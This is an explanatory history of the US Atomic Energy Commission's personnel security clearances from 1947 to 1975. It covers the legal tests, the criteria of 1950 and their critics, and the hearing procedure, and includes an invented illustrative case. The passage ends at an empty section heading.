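# Security clearances and hearings at the US Atomic Energy Commission, 1947 to 1975

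## What was a Q clearance, and who needed one?

A Q clearance was the Atomic Energy Commission's permission for a person to see secret atomic data. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear programme, including the manufacture of atomic weapons, from 1947 to 1975. It granted a clearance after investigators had interviewed people who knew the applicant and officials had judged from the resulting report that access would be safe. Most people who needed a Q clearance worked for the companies and universities that ran the AEC's plants and laboratories under contract, rather than for the government. A federal agency's opinion of their character could therefore decide whether they kept a private job.

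### From the army to the AEC

The US Army's Manhattan Engineer District, better known as the Manhattan Project, built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress gave the work to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), whose five members the President appointed with the Senate's consent. The AEC took over in January 1947 and received the army's plutonium and enriched uranium, bombs and bomb parts, plants, technical records and contracts. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), the AEC's official history of these years, describes this inheritance as little more than the remnants of the wartime organisation. By the end of 1952 the AEC had an arsenal, a much larger group of plants and laboratories, and a dozen experimental or research reactors.

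The AEC employed few of its workers directly because contractors ran its sites. The army had relied on private firms and universities to run the wartime sites, and Congress let the AEC do the same. The AEC had to own every plant that could make enough material for a bomb, but it could pay others to operate them. Congress also directed it to place research with outside institutions, public and private. General Electric therefore ran Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington State, and the University of California ran Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico. The contractors hired and paid the staff, but they had to follow the AEC's security rules and accept frequent inspections.

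### Restricted Data

A Q clearance gave access to Restricted Data, a category of information that Congress created in section 10 of the Act. The category covered all data on the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to generate power. Data left the category only when the AEC determined that publication would not harm the common defence and security.

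Restricted Data was classified from the moment it existed, whereas an ordinary military secret is classified only when an official looks at a document and decides to classify it. People in the field came to describe Restricted Data as "born classified". A physicist who worked out a bomb calculation at a university had produced Restricted Data even if no official knew that the calculation existed. Anyone who passed the data on with intent to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment if a jury recommended it. Someone who passed it on merely with reason to believe that it would help a foreign nation risked ten years in prison.

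### The legal test for access

Congress imposed the clearance requirement on contractors' staff through the contracts. Before the AEC could sign or continue a production contract, arrange for outside research or issue a licence, the other party had to agree in writing not to give anyone access to Restricted Data until two steps were complete. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had to investigate the person and report to the AEC on his or her "character, associations, and loyalty". The AEC then had to determine that giving the person access "will not endanger the common defense or security".

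After the FBI submitted its report, the AEC decided whether to grant the clearance. To grant it, the AEC had to be satisfied that giving the applicant access would not create a danger, so unresolved doubts counted against the applicant. The AEC could deny a clearance without finding that the applicant had broken a law or betrayed a secret. Congress did not specify which facts were disqualifying, and the AEC later wrote its own criteria.

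Under section 10, whether a person needed clearance depended on access to Restricted Data, not on who paid them. By 1952, according to Hewlett and Duncan, hundreds of nuclear scientists had AEC money for research in their own laboratories. These scientists needed clearance only if their work involved Restricted Data.

Under a separate rule, Congress barred the AEC's own employees from starting work, whatever the job, until the FBI had investigated them and reported, although the AEC could waive this "in case of emergency". The clause on contractors had no emergency exception, but the AEC gave emergency clearances to their staff as well. Congress also required the AEC to provide an administrative review for any employee it decided to dismiss. It made no such provision for contractors' employees, who were the majority, so their chance of a hearing depended on the AEC's own rules.

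The FBI could not investigate the whole wartime workforce at once, so Congress allowed people who had access to atomic secrets under the army to keep that access until they were investigated. The physicist Sergio de Benedetti, for example, received a Manhattan District clearance in 1946 and his Q clearance in 1948.

### Q clearances and P approvals

The P approval ranked below the Q clearance. It was based on a search of government files and gave no access to Restricted Data. AEC security officials called it an administrative precaution, not a clearance, and set no minimum for the check. The AEC added another grade, the L clearance, later, in the mid-1950s.

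Nobody has firmly established where the letters came from. According to a story published by Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, a security officer took P, S and Q from the initials of the Personnel Security Questionnaire and used S for frequent visitors who would see no Restricted Data. The plant could not trace the story's origin.

The everyday workings are clearest in Holmes & Narver's *Completion Report, Eniwetok Proving Ground Facilities* (1951). Holmes & Narver was a Los Angeles engineering firm that built the AEC's test site on Eniwetok, an atoll in the Pacific. Everyone it hired, at home or overseas, needed at least a P approval. The firm dealt with five arrangements:

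| Name | What came first | What the holder could see |
|---|---|---|
| P approval | A search of government files | Information up to Secret, but no Restricted Data |
| Q clearance | A full investigation by the FBI | Restricted Data and other secrets, as the job required |
| QP clearance | A file search, then a full investigation, on one application | P access at first and Q access later |
| QR clearance | An earlier Q clearance that had lapsed when the holder left AEC work | The same as Q |
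| QE clearance | A senior official's consent in an emergency, before the full investigation ended | The same as Q |

The holder of a Q clearance could see only the information their job required, a rule known as "need to know". The AEC kept its most sensitive subjects, such as the number of bombs in the stockpile, the rate of production and the work on thermonuclear weapons, in separate compartments. Before it gave a cleared person access to one of these compartments, it checked the files again for derogatory information, meaning anything that counted against clearance.

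Each applicant to Holmes & Narver filled in a questionnaire on past jobs and addresses, citizenship and membership of organisations, and gave fingerprints. Applicants almost always made mistakes on the form, so an interviewer usually had to go through the entries with them. The firm then sent the papers to the AEC's security office in Los Angeles. By 1953 the firm was also vetting applicants itself before it sent their papers. It asked former employers and two private detective agencies about each applicant, and dropped about 11 per cent as a result.

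### File checks and full investigations

A file check searches existing records for a name or a set of fingerprints, while a full field investigation includes interviews with people who know the applicant. Holmes & Narver's first year on Eniwetok showed how much a file check could miss. From January 1949 the firm sent men to the atoll on P approvals based on FBI and police files in the Los Angeles area. The check took only a few days, but it could not find records from anywhere else. When the FBI's full reports on the same men arrived, they contained considerable derogatory information about men already on the site.

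In August 1949 the AEC's security officials at Los Alamos stopped most of these local checks and required a search of the FBI's central files in Washington, which usually took at least thirty days. They soon made an exception for Hawaii, where a local check was enough for anyone who had lived in the islands for ten years.

Full investigations were slow and expensive, so the AEC tried to order no more investigations than it needed. In the period before the 1954 tests, a Q clearance for Holmes & Narver's workers took about 102 days on average, against four or five days for a local P approval. In the autumn of 1949, and again in the spring of 1950, the AEC told the firm to hold back Q applications for men who might leave before the site became sensitive. But construction grew, and by late 1950 the firm had to apply for Q clearances for nearly all the P-approved men who would stay past 15 January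 1951. For the 1954 tests, the AEC required a Q clearance for everyone at the Pacific site from the start of that year, including ordinary construction workers.

Emergency clearance was the other way to avoid the delay. Holmes & Narver requested it only 13 times and reported no trouble in any of those cases.

### Why the Civil Service Commission took over most investigations

Under the 1946 Act, the FBI had to investigate everyone who needed access, from weapon designers to filing clerks. The AEC's Santa Fe office alone, which supervised Los Alamos and much of the other weapons work, sent the FBI about 21,000 requests in the two years to June 1952. AEC and FBI officials had discussed whether they could interpret the Act to allow a lighter investigation for less sensitive jobs. They expected this to reduce the FBI's workload, speed up the cases of key people and reduce the use of emergency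 clearances, which they knew were a weak point.

In April 1952 Congress moved most investigations of contractors' staff to the Civil Service Commission, the agency that examined applicants for ordinary federal jobs. The FBI continued to investigate the AEC's own employees, contractors' staff in the most sensitive posts, and any case that raised a question of disloyalty. In the first year after the change took effect on 1 July 1952, the Santa Fe office sent 7,268 requests to the Civil Service Commission and 3,692 to the FBI. To divide the cases, the AEC had to sort contractors' jobs by the sensitivity of the data each involved.

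*Public Law 164* (1953) wrote the division of labour into the Atomic Energy Act in more detail. A majority of the commissioners had to certify which positions were important or sensitive enough to require an FBI investigation. The President could also send any group or class of cases back to the FBI. If the Civil Service Commission found data suggesting that a person was "of questionable loyalty", it had to pass the case to the FBI for a full field investigation. For someone in a routine job, a visit from the FBI had therefore become a sign that the first investigators had found such data. The test for access stayed the same whichever agency wrote the report.

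### Loyalty and security

President Truman's loyalty programme, which began in March 1947, ran alongside the AEC's clearance system. It covered federal employees, and its test was whether there were reasonable grounds to believe that a person was disloyal. The AEC's test was whether it was safe to let a person see Restricted Data, and it applied to private employees too. A loyal person could fail the AEC's test, since the FBI also reported on character and associations. The AEC's own staff, as federal employees, had to pass both tests.

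Congress set the AEC's clearance test in August 1946, seven months before Truman's order on the loyalty of civil servants. *An Administrative History of Personnel Security Programs in the Atomic Energy Commission* (Wulf, 1976) derives the AEC's programme from the civil service loyalty rules. Wulf knew the system from inside as an AEC security officer, but the dates fit this account poorly.

The army's rules for contractors look like a closer precedent. *A Study of the Federal Industrial Personnel Security Programs* (Young, 1965) explains that from March 1946 a War Department contractor needed the government's written consent before showing an employee secret data. The commander of the Manhattan District was one of three officers who could give it, and the test was whether employing the person would be "inimical to the interests of the United States". Five months later, Congress gave the AEC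 a similar test for judging the risk posed by private employers' staff. The armed services continued to clear their own contractors separately from the AEC.

### The officials and boards

The five commissioners held the legal power to decide who could see Restricted Data, but they left nearly all cases to others. The General Manager, the AEC's chief executive under the commissioners, normally made the final decision to refuse or revoke a clearance. The Manager of Operations who ran each region was responsible for screening investigative files there, granting clearances in cases without serious doubt, and appointing boards to hear the rest. A Personnel Security Board, or local board, usually with three members, heard the evidence in a doubtful case and made a recommendation. The Personnel Security Review Board, or Review Board, in Washington gave further advice on cases that a local board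 had already heard.

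## What counted against an applicant or employee?

An FBI report on an applicant might include a drink-driving conviction, a brother in the Communist Party or a gap in the applicant's account of the past. From April 1948, a Manager of Operations judged such facts against the AEC's criteria, which listed the kinds of derogatory information that put a clearance in doubt.

### From nine interim items to a published list

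In 1947 officials in Washington judged doubtful files without a published list of criteria. On 15 April 1948 the General Manager transferred the screening of files to the regional managers in bulletin GM-80, and attached nine interim criteria. A manager used them to decide whether a report contained "substantially derogatory" information, which was too serious to pass over at the first screening. If the report contained none, the manager could grant the clearance.

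The AEC spent the rest of 1948 drawing up a fuller list from its experience of real cases, and published it in the Federal Register on 5 January 1949. The Army, Navy and Air Force, which cleared their own contractors, had no common list until the Defense Department's first six criteria, which Young dates to 7 November 1949.

The AEC adopted a revised list of criteria on 17 November 1950, two months after its new hearing procedure appeared in the Federal Register on 19 September. The Ninth Semiannual Report to Congress (Atomic Energy Commission, 1951) includes both. In its introduction to the criteria, the AEC explained that the September procedure had given the managers considerable responsibility, so they needed uniform standards.

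The revised list had nine items in Category A and nine in Category B. For each item, the AEC required grounds for a "reasonable belief" that it was true, a much lower standard than a criminal court requires.

### Category A

A reasonable belief that a Category A item was true created a presumption that the person was a security risk. The first four items counted against an applicant if either the applicant or the applicant's husband or wife had done one of these things:

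1. Committed or attempted sabotage, espionage, treason or sedition, or helped someone else to do so.
2. Formed an association with foreign spies, with people reliably reported to be under suspicion of spying, or with representatives of a nation whose interests might be hostile to those of the United States. Chance meetings and normal business or official dealings did not ordinarily count.
3. Joined an organisation that the Attorney General had declared to be totalitarian, fascist, communist or subversive, to favour violence against other people's constitutional rights, or to seek a change of government by unconstitutional means.
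4. Advocated revolution by force, in public or in private, to change the American form of government.

The other five concerned only the applicant, who must have:

5. Deliberately left significant information out of the security questionnaire, or falsified it.
6. Broken or ignored security rules badly enough to endanger the common defence and security.
7. Been insane in the judgment of a court, spent time in an asylum under a legal order, or had treatment for a serious mental or neurological disorder, with no evidence of a cure.
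8. Acquired convictions for felonies that pointed to habitual criminal tendencies.
9. Used alcohol or drugs habitually and to excess, with no adequate evidence of rehabilitation.

The item on organisations exempted members who left when the Attorney General identified the organisation as subversive, or who otherwise showed that they rejected its subversive aims. But a person who had been active before the Attorney General identified it could still be presumed a risk if he or she had held a position from which those aims should have been apparent.

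The AEC also told its managers that if an applicant had left something unfavourable off the questionnaire, they could in many cases fairly conclude that the omission was deliberate. On paper, an applicant who had forgotten an embarrassing membership looked much the same as one who had hidden it.

### Category B

Category B covered facts that might or might not point to a risk. The first seven items again applied to the husband or wife as well as the applicant:

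1. A sympathetic interest in totalitarian, fascist, communist or other subversive ideologies.
2. A sympathetic association with members of the Communist Party, or with leading members of an organisation on the Attorney General's list. Chance meetings and ordinary business contacts were again excluded.
3. Identification with a front organisation for a subversive group, if the person's own views were sympathetic to subversive "lines" or coincided with them.
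4. Identification with an organisation that members of subversive groups had infiltrated, if the person shared such views or if other activities suggested that he or she might belong to the infiltrators or sympathise with them.
5. A husband, wife, parent, brother, sister or child living in a hostile nation, or in a country it controlled or occupied, if the applicant's own views or activities were sympathetic to subversive "lines".
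6. A close and continuing association with anyone, including a friend or relative, who had subversive interests or associations of the kinds already listed.
7. A past association of that closeness which distance had interrupted, if the two people would probably resume contact.

The last two items concerned the applicant alone:

8. Conscientious objection to military service in wartime, unless it was clearly due to religious convictions.
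9. Signs of unreliability or of an inability to keep important matters confidential; wilful or grossly careless disclosure of secrets; abuse of trust; dishonesty; or homosexuality.

Under the AEC's definition, an applicant could have a "close continuing association" with someone by living at the same address, visiting often, or communicating often by any means. Weekly letters to a communist sister met the definition, regardless of their content.

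Eleven of the eighteen items dealt with espionage, politics or foreign ties, and only those eleven also covered the applicant's husband or wife. Most of the conduct in Category B was lawful. Four days after it adopted the criteria, the AEC approved a personnel policy that barred managers from considering political affiliation or family relationships when they hired or promoted its own staff, "except as necessitated by security requirements", an exception that left the eleven items in force.

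Foreign citizenship was not on the list because the AEC dealt with it separately. Under a policy of March 1949, it treated clearing any foreign citizen as a risk that did not arise with an American. It would begin processing a foreign citizen only if the job was essential to its programme and the person had very unusual skills that no available American had to a comparable degree. It then weighed the benefit of employing the person against the possible risk.

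### How officials were to weigh the facts

In a Category A case, the official began with a presumption of risk and looked for something strong enough to overcome it. In a Category B case, the official first had to decide whether there was any such presumption by weighing the extent of the person's activities and his or her attitudes and convictions. The 1950 text did not list the date of the conduct among these factors, but by 1963 the AEC also required officials to consider when the activities took place and how much time had passed since.

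Information in either category counted as substantially derogatory and established doubt about eligibility, and the manager had to refer the file to the Director of Security in Washington. The AEC called its list of eighteen items incomplete and left managers free to treat other facts as derogatory, so a file that matched none of the items did not guarantee a clearance.

The AEC told its officials to reach an "over-all, common-sense judgment" on everything in the file. They had to give due weight to favourable information and consider what responsible people thought of the applicant's integrity. They also had to consider whether the person would handle Restricted Data directly or only work near areas that contained it, and whether he or she had worked in the atomic programme before. Their decision had to balance "the cost to the program of not having his services" against any possible risk.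 The General Manager could ask the contractor and the AEC's own staff how losing the person would affect the programme.

The instruction to consider what the AEC would lose by refusing someone clearance is hard to reconcile with the legal test, which required the AEC to determine that access would not endanger the common defence and security. Congress had not told the AEC to accept some danger to keep a good physicist. The instruction and the test are compatible if losing the physicist would itself weaken the country's defence, since the AEC would then be comparing one danger with another. But this argument works only for people who are hard to replace, so it would have helped a typist much less than a weapons designer with the same file.

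### Edward Condon and Frank Graham

The commissioners had reasoned this way in 1948, before they published any list, in the case of Edward Condon. Condon was a physicist who directed the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory. He already held a clearance, but his atomic work required a new investigation under the 1946 Act. In March 1948 a subcommittee of the House Committee on Un-American Activities, which looked for communists in public life, called him one of the weakest links in the country's atomic security.

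The five commissioners took up the case themselves. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Agenda* (1948) for the week of 6 July lists Condon's clearance for a closed session on 8 July, immediately before an item on basic security policy. According to Physics Today's *Condon Cleared* (1948), the commissioners examined the reports of two FBI investigations and other information, and announced their decision in a memorandum on 15 July. They gave two reasons for continuing the clearance. All five had "no question whatever" about Condon's loyalty, and they considered the clearance to be in the best interests of the atomic energy programme. The AEC later turned the second reason into its instruction on cost.

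Frank Graham's case concerned associations more directly. Graham was president of the University of North Carolina and headed the Oak Ridge Institute of Nuclear Studies, a group of southern universities that worked with the AEC. He had campaigned for civil liberties and economic reform, and had lent his name to many causes, some of which had communists among their supporters. In December 1948 the commissioners cleared him unanimously. They accepted that the associations were real and that associations could be evidence of risk, but held that his mattered only for what they revealed about the man himself. They believed he had joined these groups for purposes in keeping with American traditions, and that the contact had neither damaged his integrity nor given him any sympathy for communism. They added that his continued participation would benefit the programme.

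Under the criteria of November 1950, Graham's memberships could have brought him within the Category B items on front organisations and infiltrated ones. Both items depended partly on whether the person's own views were sympathetic to subversive "lines", and the commissioners had asked a similar question about Graham. But Condon and Graham were nationally known, and their cases went to the five commissioners. Most applicants had neither advantage, and a local official who cleared a machinist in a doubtful case had less authority with which to defend the decision if it turned out badly.

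### An invented file

The following case is invented. In January 1951 a contractor at Hanford wants to hire Robert Hale, a 34-year-old metallurgist, to work on plutonium. The FBI's report contains five facts about him:

| Fact in the file | How the criteria of November 1950 apply |
|---|---|
| In 1940 and 1941 he belonged to a political club that the Attorney General declared subversive in 1947 | Category A if he held a position in which he should have known the club's aims; probably not if he only attended lectures, since he left long before the declaration |
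| He did not mention the club on his questionnaire | Category A if the omission was deliberate, which the manager may infer because the fact is unfavourable |
| His wife visits her brother, a Communist Party member, every month | Category B, as a close continuing association, because the item covers a wife's contacts |
| A court fined him for drunken driving in 1946 | Neither category: one offence does not show habitual drinking or habitual crime |
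| Former employers praise his honesty, and few metallurgists have his experience | Favourable information and a cost to the programme, both of which the official must weigh |

Hale's file contains substantially derogatory information, so the manager cannot clear him and has to refer the file to Washington. Hale's most serious problem is that he left his club membership off the questionnaire. If he was an ordinary member, the membership alone would probably not have created a presumption of risk, but the omission may well do so.

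Suppose Hale explains in an interview that he went to four meetings ten years ago and forgot about them. An official who believes him can set aside the Category A item, decide that the brother-in-law has no influence on the household, and clear Hale because Hanford needs metallurgists. An official who finds the explanation too convenient can deny him clearance under the same criteria and on the same facts. The criteria determine which facts the officials must discuss, but not which official is right.

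### The stricter test of 1953

On 27 April 1953 President Eisenhower replaced Truman's loyalty programme with Executive Order 10450. The order let an agency hire or keep someone only if this was "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". The order applied to federal employees, so the AEC's own staff now had to meet its test as well as the one in the 1946 Act.

The change left officials less room for balancing. The AEC had already resolved doubts against the applicant, but an official applying the 1946 Act could still weigh a small risk against the loss of a valuable scientist and conclude that clearance would not endanger the country. It was harder to conclude from the same mixed file that employment was *clearly* consistent with national security. If Hale had applied for a post on the AEC's own staff in the summer of 1953, his brother-in-law and his questionnaire would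 have counted more against him, and his rare skills would have counted less in his favor.

As Young recounts, the three military departments adopted a test almost identical to the one in Eisenhower's order for their contractors' employees on 4 May 1953, a week after he signed it, together with 22 criteria. The statutory test still applied to AEC contractors' employees. The AEC did not publish new criteria until 1956, when it combined them with the hearing procedure in one regulation covering both its own and its contractors' employees. In 1960 Eisenhower ordered a very similar test, "clearly consistent with the national interest", for contractors' employees across the government.

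In 1969 a federal appeals court ruled that the "clearly consistent" test was compatible with due process. Wulf describes the case of Adams, an electronics technician at a defence contractor who held a Secret clearance and applied for Top Secret access in 1962. A Defense Department board found that he had engaged in homosexual acts, suspended his Secret clearance and refused him the higher one. The court upheld the board, ruling that the government did not have to show a clear and present danger that Adams would misuse his access.

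### Harold Green's criticism

Harold Green, a lawyer who had worked for the AEC, argued in 1955 that the criteria were vague and gave officials no way to measure the risk a person posed. The AEC held that the criteria were meant to guide judgment and did not decide cases. The 1950 text already described them as "aids to the Manager of Operations".

The charge of vagueness is true of only some items. An official could check whether the Attorney General had listed an organisation, whether a court had convicted someone of a felony, or whether a parent lived in Poland. But the official could not settle from any record whether a person had a "sympathetic interest" in an ideology or showed "manifest tendencies" towards unreliability. Several items in Category B also depended on subversive "lines", a term the AEC did not define. If the Communist Party supported racial equality, for example, a civil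 rights campaigner's view coincided with one of its lines.

Green's argument about risk was stronger. A security official needs to know how likely a person is to reveal secrets, how it would happen, and how much damage it would do. The AEC explained how it might happen only in the item on relatives abroad, which said that a hostile government might threaten the relatives to force the applicant to give up information or commit sabotage. It gave no such explanation for conscientious objectors, and one is hard to think of. A person who refuses, for political reasons, to fight may be disloyal, or may simply hold unpopular beliefs openly, which a spy would not normally do.

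The AEC's reply answers a different complaint, that officials applied the list mechanically. The Condon and Graham cases are good evidence that they did not always do so. But if the list only guided officials' judgment, they still needed a standard for judging, and the one the AEC gave them was common sense. The reply is even weaker for Category A, where a reasonable belief that a single item applied created a presumption the applicant had to overcome.

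The AEC probably could not have measured risk reliably. There were too few known atomic spies to show which traits predicted betrayal, and numerical scores for drinking or for communist relatives would have made guesses look precise. Even without statistics, the AEC could have asked officials to write down how a particular fact might lead to a disclosure, as it had done for relatives abroad, and to disregard any fact for which they could not do so.

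### Drug use

The AEC rewrote its criteria on drugs on 4 May 1967. In 1950 drug use had counted against a person only if it was habitual and excessive. Wulf explains that the AEC now separated habitual from occasional use and added hallucinogenic drugs, in which it included marijuana. Habitual use of a narcotic or a hallucinogen, without evidence of rehabilitation, went into Category A. Any other use, even of a single marijuana cigarette, went into Category B and raised a question about a clearance, unless a doctor had prescribed or administered the drug.

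A Category A drug case normally went forward for possible consideration by a local board. In a Category B case, an official first looked at how much of the drug the person had used, when and in what circumstances, and what he or she intended to do in future. The official could interview the person or ask for more investigation, and sent the case to a board only if doubts remained.

By the early 1970s drug cases were becoming more frequent at the AEC and its contractors, and marijuana was the drug most often involved. Heroin almost never came up, although a few former addicts applied while taking methadone, a substitute that doctors gave under government controls.

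The AEC gave two reasons for treating drug use as a risk. The first was coercion. Possession of marijuana was a felony in most of the United States, so a user had something to hide and might be put under pressure. The second was loss of self-control. In a staff paper of March 1967, AEC officials wrote that they meant to identify conduct for "further inquiry as leading to possible loss of self control", not to punish drug use or discourage it among the public. The AEC had earlier given Green the same answer, that the criteria raised questions but did not decide cases.

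If the danger was that marijuana users could be coerced, legalising the drug would have removed most of that danger. But Wulf thought the AEC would probably go on refusing habitual users whatever the courts did about legalisation, because so little was known about the drug's long-term effects on behaviour.

### Homosexuality

The 1950 list mentioned homosexuality in a single word at the end of the Category B item on unreliability, after abuse of trust and dishonesty. The later, harsher wording covered anyone who "is a homosexual or other sexual pervert", or who had engaged in such conduct "without adequate evidence of rehabilitation". According to Wulf, it also extended to the applicant's husband or wife. The AEC treated homosexuality as a condition from which a person could recover, in much the same terms as alcoholism.

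According to Wulf, an official in these cases interviewed the applicant about the extent and period of the activity, the time since the last act, and the applicant's present attitude. If the official still suspected current involvement, the applicant saw an AEC consulting psychiatrist. A local board heard the case only if doubts remained after both steps. Officials gave less weight to a single act or a distant history than to the likelihood of habitual activity now or in the future.

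Many cases never reached a decision, because applicants withdrew after the interview or before a board could act. Some employees resigned while the AEC was reinvestigating them. In Wulf's opinion, officials took a withdrawal or resignation as an admission of guilt and a sign of weak character or emotional instability. This was a poor inference, because a hearing would have required the person to discuss his or her sex life before a panel of strangers, at a time when homosexual acts were a crime in most states. A stable and trustworthy person might well have preferred to find another job.

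The AEC's stated concern was again coercion. Wulf thought the court decisions of the early 1970s were moving towards the view that homosexuality alone might not justify a refusal, but that fear of exposure could. On that reasoning, homosexual applicants who had told everybody posed the least risk, because nobody could threaten to expose them. Yet the AEC's criterion required evidence of rehabilitation and made no allowance for openness. A man who lived openly with a male partner met the criterion's definition and could satisfy the AEC only if he stopped doing so.

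### The list in 1975

When Congress split up the AEC in January 1975, its clearance programme passed to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which took over the weapons work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the new regulator of civilian reactors, adopted the AEC's rules in March. According to the Federal Register's *Revision and Clarification of Criteria and Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access* (1982), the NRC made only minor amendments in 1977 and still had 22 criteria in Categories A and B when it reviewed them a few years later. Its staff found many of the criteria outdated, and some members of the public had criticised those on homosexuality and military service. In 1982 the NRC merged the two categories, cut the list to 13 criteria, and deleted homosexuality, refusal to serve in the armed forces, relatives in hostile countries and every reference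 to a spouse's conduct.

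## How did a doubtful file become a decision?

Under the rules the AEC issued in September 1950, a doubtful file went from the regional manager to a three-member local board and back to the manager, who then recommended a decision to the General Manager in Washington. If the manager recommended refusal, the person could ask the Review Board to consider the case as well. The General Manager made the decision and could reject all the advice. In early 1947 the AEC had no published rules for doubtful cases, and the people concerned had no right to a hearing.

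### Central screening in 1947

During the war, the army dealt with doubtful cases quickly and privately. It dismissed people for administrative reasons or moved them to less sensitive jobs, without a review. It also cleared many people as calculated risks, because few others could do atomic research, and kept some of them under surveillance. The AEC followed the army's procedures until 14 February 1947, when its General Manager, Carroll Wilson, replaced them.

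Under Wilson's system, officials in Washington read every report. The regional offices sent applicants' questionnaires to a Personnel Security Section at headquarters, which passed them to the FBI and reviewed the reports that came back. If a report contained nothing derogatory, the Acting Director of Security granted the clearance. If it did, a second reader in the section reviewed it. When that reader judged that the information was not substantially derogatory, the Acting Director granted the clearance and "invited" the regional office's attention to the problem, so officials called these files "invite cases". A machinist with an old conviction, for example, could start work with the same access as anyone else, but the local security officers would know about the conviction.

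The section held any file that contained substantially derogatory information, either for more investigation or for Wilson's decision. Wilson could grant the clearance as an invite case, refuse it, stop considering an applicant for employment, or refer the file to the five commissioners. From May 1947 he could also appoint an ad hoc board to study the case and advise him.

That summer the commissioners decided some of the hardest cases themselves. The cases had been waiting since January and involved people from the Manhattan Project whom the AEC had to reinvestigate. One came from Brookhaven, a research laboratory on Long Island. A panel of outside experts recommended clearance but stressed the risks, and the commissioners accepted its report by four votes to one. Hewlett and Duncan recount that the commissioners considered thirteen cases between other business in late July and early August.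 They cleared three people, put off four for further investigation and refused six, recommending further hearings for three of those six. The AEC later changed its procedure to hold the hearing before making a decision.

### The first Review Board

In July 1947 the commissioners agreed to create a Review Board. They were still setting it up at the end of the year, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Third Semiannual Report to the Congress* (1948). Its chairman was Owen Roberts, a former Supreme Court justice. The other members were Karl Compton, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; Joseph Grew, a diplomat and former Under Secretary of State; and two company presidents, George Humphrey of M. A. Hanna and H. W. Prentis of Armstrong Cork.

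The board advised the AEC on individual cases and on the standards for judging them. Its members were prominent enough to disagree with the AEC without much fear for their careers. But at least one had a connection to the atomic programme through MIT, one of the nine universities behind the company that ran Brookhaven under contract to the AEC.

All five members of the board resigned in the summer of 1948, and it stopped work in September. Three of them were running a university or a company at the time, so they may have had little time for the work. The AEC soon decided it needed a permanent board, and announced one on 10 March 1949.

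### The two changes of 15 April 1948

The AEC told Congress that the FBI had completed more than 40,000 full investigations for it in the commission's first year. One section in Washington had to review the reports. On 15 April 1948, bulletin GM-80 moved this work to the regional managers, but only the General Manager could refuse or revoke a clearance.

Every refusal needed a decision in Washington, which gave applicants some protection from a harsh local official. But a manager could grant a clearance without consulting anyone, so the AEC had less protection from a lenient one who wrongly judged a report to be harmless.

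On the same day, the AEC adopted an interim procedure for hearings. It covered AEC staff and contractors' employees who needed clearance, but only those already in the programme. The AEC used it when new and substantially derogatory information about such a person emerged. In most cases it offered a hearing before deciding whether to revoke the clearance, although it suspended some people's access in the meantime.

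The AEC gave the person as detailed an account of its doubts as it thought possible. The person could answer in writing and then appear before a local board, which made a recommendation to the manager. The manager then made a recommendation to the General Manager. If the manager's recommendation was unfavourable, the person could appeal to the Review Board, and the General Manager could also consult the board on his own initiative. But the first Review Board stopped work five months after the procedure began, and for the next six months people still had a formal right of appeal but no board was sitting to hear them.

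The commissioners were still dealing with individual cases on the day these changes took effect. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Meeting No. 166* (1948) records their discussion of Eric Nicol, the staff's tentative choice for Director of Organization and Personnel. Nicol was already a consultant to the AEC, with an emergency clearance and access to Restricted Data. Wilson had recently reported allegations against Nicol, which his business associates said were unfounded. The commissioners agreed not to appoint him until they had a complete FBI report and he had a full clearance. In the meantime they kept him on as a consultant with access to Restricted Data, even though the doubts about him had held up his appointment.

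### From screening to the statement of charges

The AEC replaced the interim procedure with detailed rules on 19 September 1950. Robert Hale, the invented metallurgist whom a Hanford contractor wants to hire in January 1951, would be among the first applicants under them. His FBI report mentions a brother-in-law in the Communist Party and a political club that he left off his questionnaire.

A local security official who found substantially derogatory information in a report held the file. At the Santa Fe Operations Office, for example, local security branches sent these "hold" cases to the regional office, where officials checked whether the information was substantially derogatory. The regional office then sent the file to Washington with a recommendation, and officials there normally authorised either an informal interview or a hearing.

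Before late 1950, if a case concerned a person's character or habits rather than loyalty, some of Santa Fe's local offices sometimes discussed it confidentially with the employer to find out whether the firm still wanted the person. An applicant could have lost a job offer this way without a formal refusal or any explanation. Washington then banned such conversations unless it had authorised them. Santa Fe's officials thought the ban was right, because the practice could have embarrassed the AEC, but the ban also sent more cases through the slow and expensive process for holds.

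The ad hoc board began using informal interviews in May 1947. An AEC security official went through parts of the investigative report with the person being investigated, usually to see whether there was an innocent explanation that the AEC could check. The interview might also produce new leads. Afterwards the manager could grant the clearance, ask for more investigation or recommend a hearing. Officials skipped the interview if the evidence clearly fell within the criteria and an interview was unlikely to settle the matter.

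An interview could end Hale's case within days if the official accepted his explanation about the club. In this example, the official does not accept it, and Washington authorises a hearing.

If Hale already worked at Hanford, the manager would now have to decide whether he could stay in his job until the case ended. Suspension was not automatic. The Atomic Energy Commission required the manager to consult its own staff and the contractor first, and to decide "without undue delay". A member of the AEC's own staff who lost a clearance in the final decision also lost the job, but a contractor could keep an employee without clearance if it had work that did not involve Restricted Data.

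The manager or a representative then personally delivered the statement of charges, which the AEC called a notification letter. The letter had to describe the information behind the doubt as specifically as security allowed and explain the person's rights at a hearing. The person also received a copy of the procedure and the name of an official who could answer questions.

Hale has ten days to answer the charges in writing and say that he will attend a hearing. The manager can give him longer if Hale has a good reason. If he does not reply, he loses his right to a hearing, and the manager sends the General Manager a recommendation based on the existing record, which would consist largely of the reports that had caused the doubt.

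### Choosing the local board

Once Hale replied, the manager had to appoint a board of three and name one of them chairman. The manager chose them from a panel of AEC employees, contractors' employees and other people the manager considered qualified. Every member needed a full Q clearance. Where practicable, at least one had to know Hale's general field of work, so the board might include a metallurgist or an engineer.

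The AEC barred from the board anyone who had prejudged the case, was biased, or knew something that would make an impartial recommendation awkward. The manager had to tell Hale the members' names at once, and Hale had 72 hours to challenge any of them. He had to give a reason, and the manager decided whether it was good enough. If it was, the manager appointed a replacement.

The chairman had to give Hale at least 48 hours' notice of the time and place of the hearing. If the board thought the charges did not cover everything it needed to examine, it could suggest that the manager amend them. It could also ask the manager for more investigation. The manager could assign someone to help the board bring out the facts, but that person could not take part in its deliberations or give it an opinion on the case.

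### From the board to the General Manager

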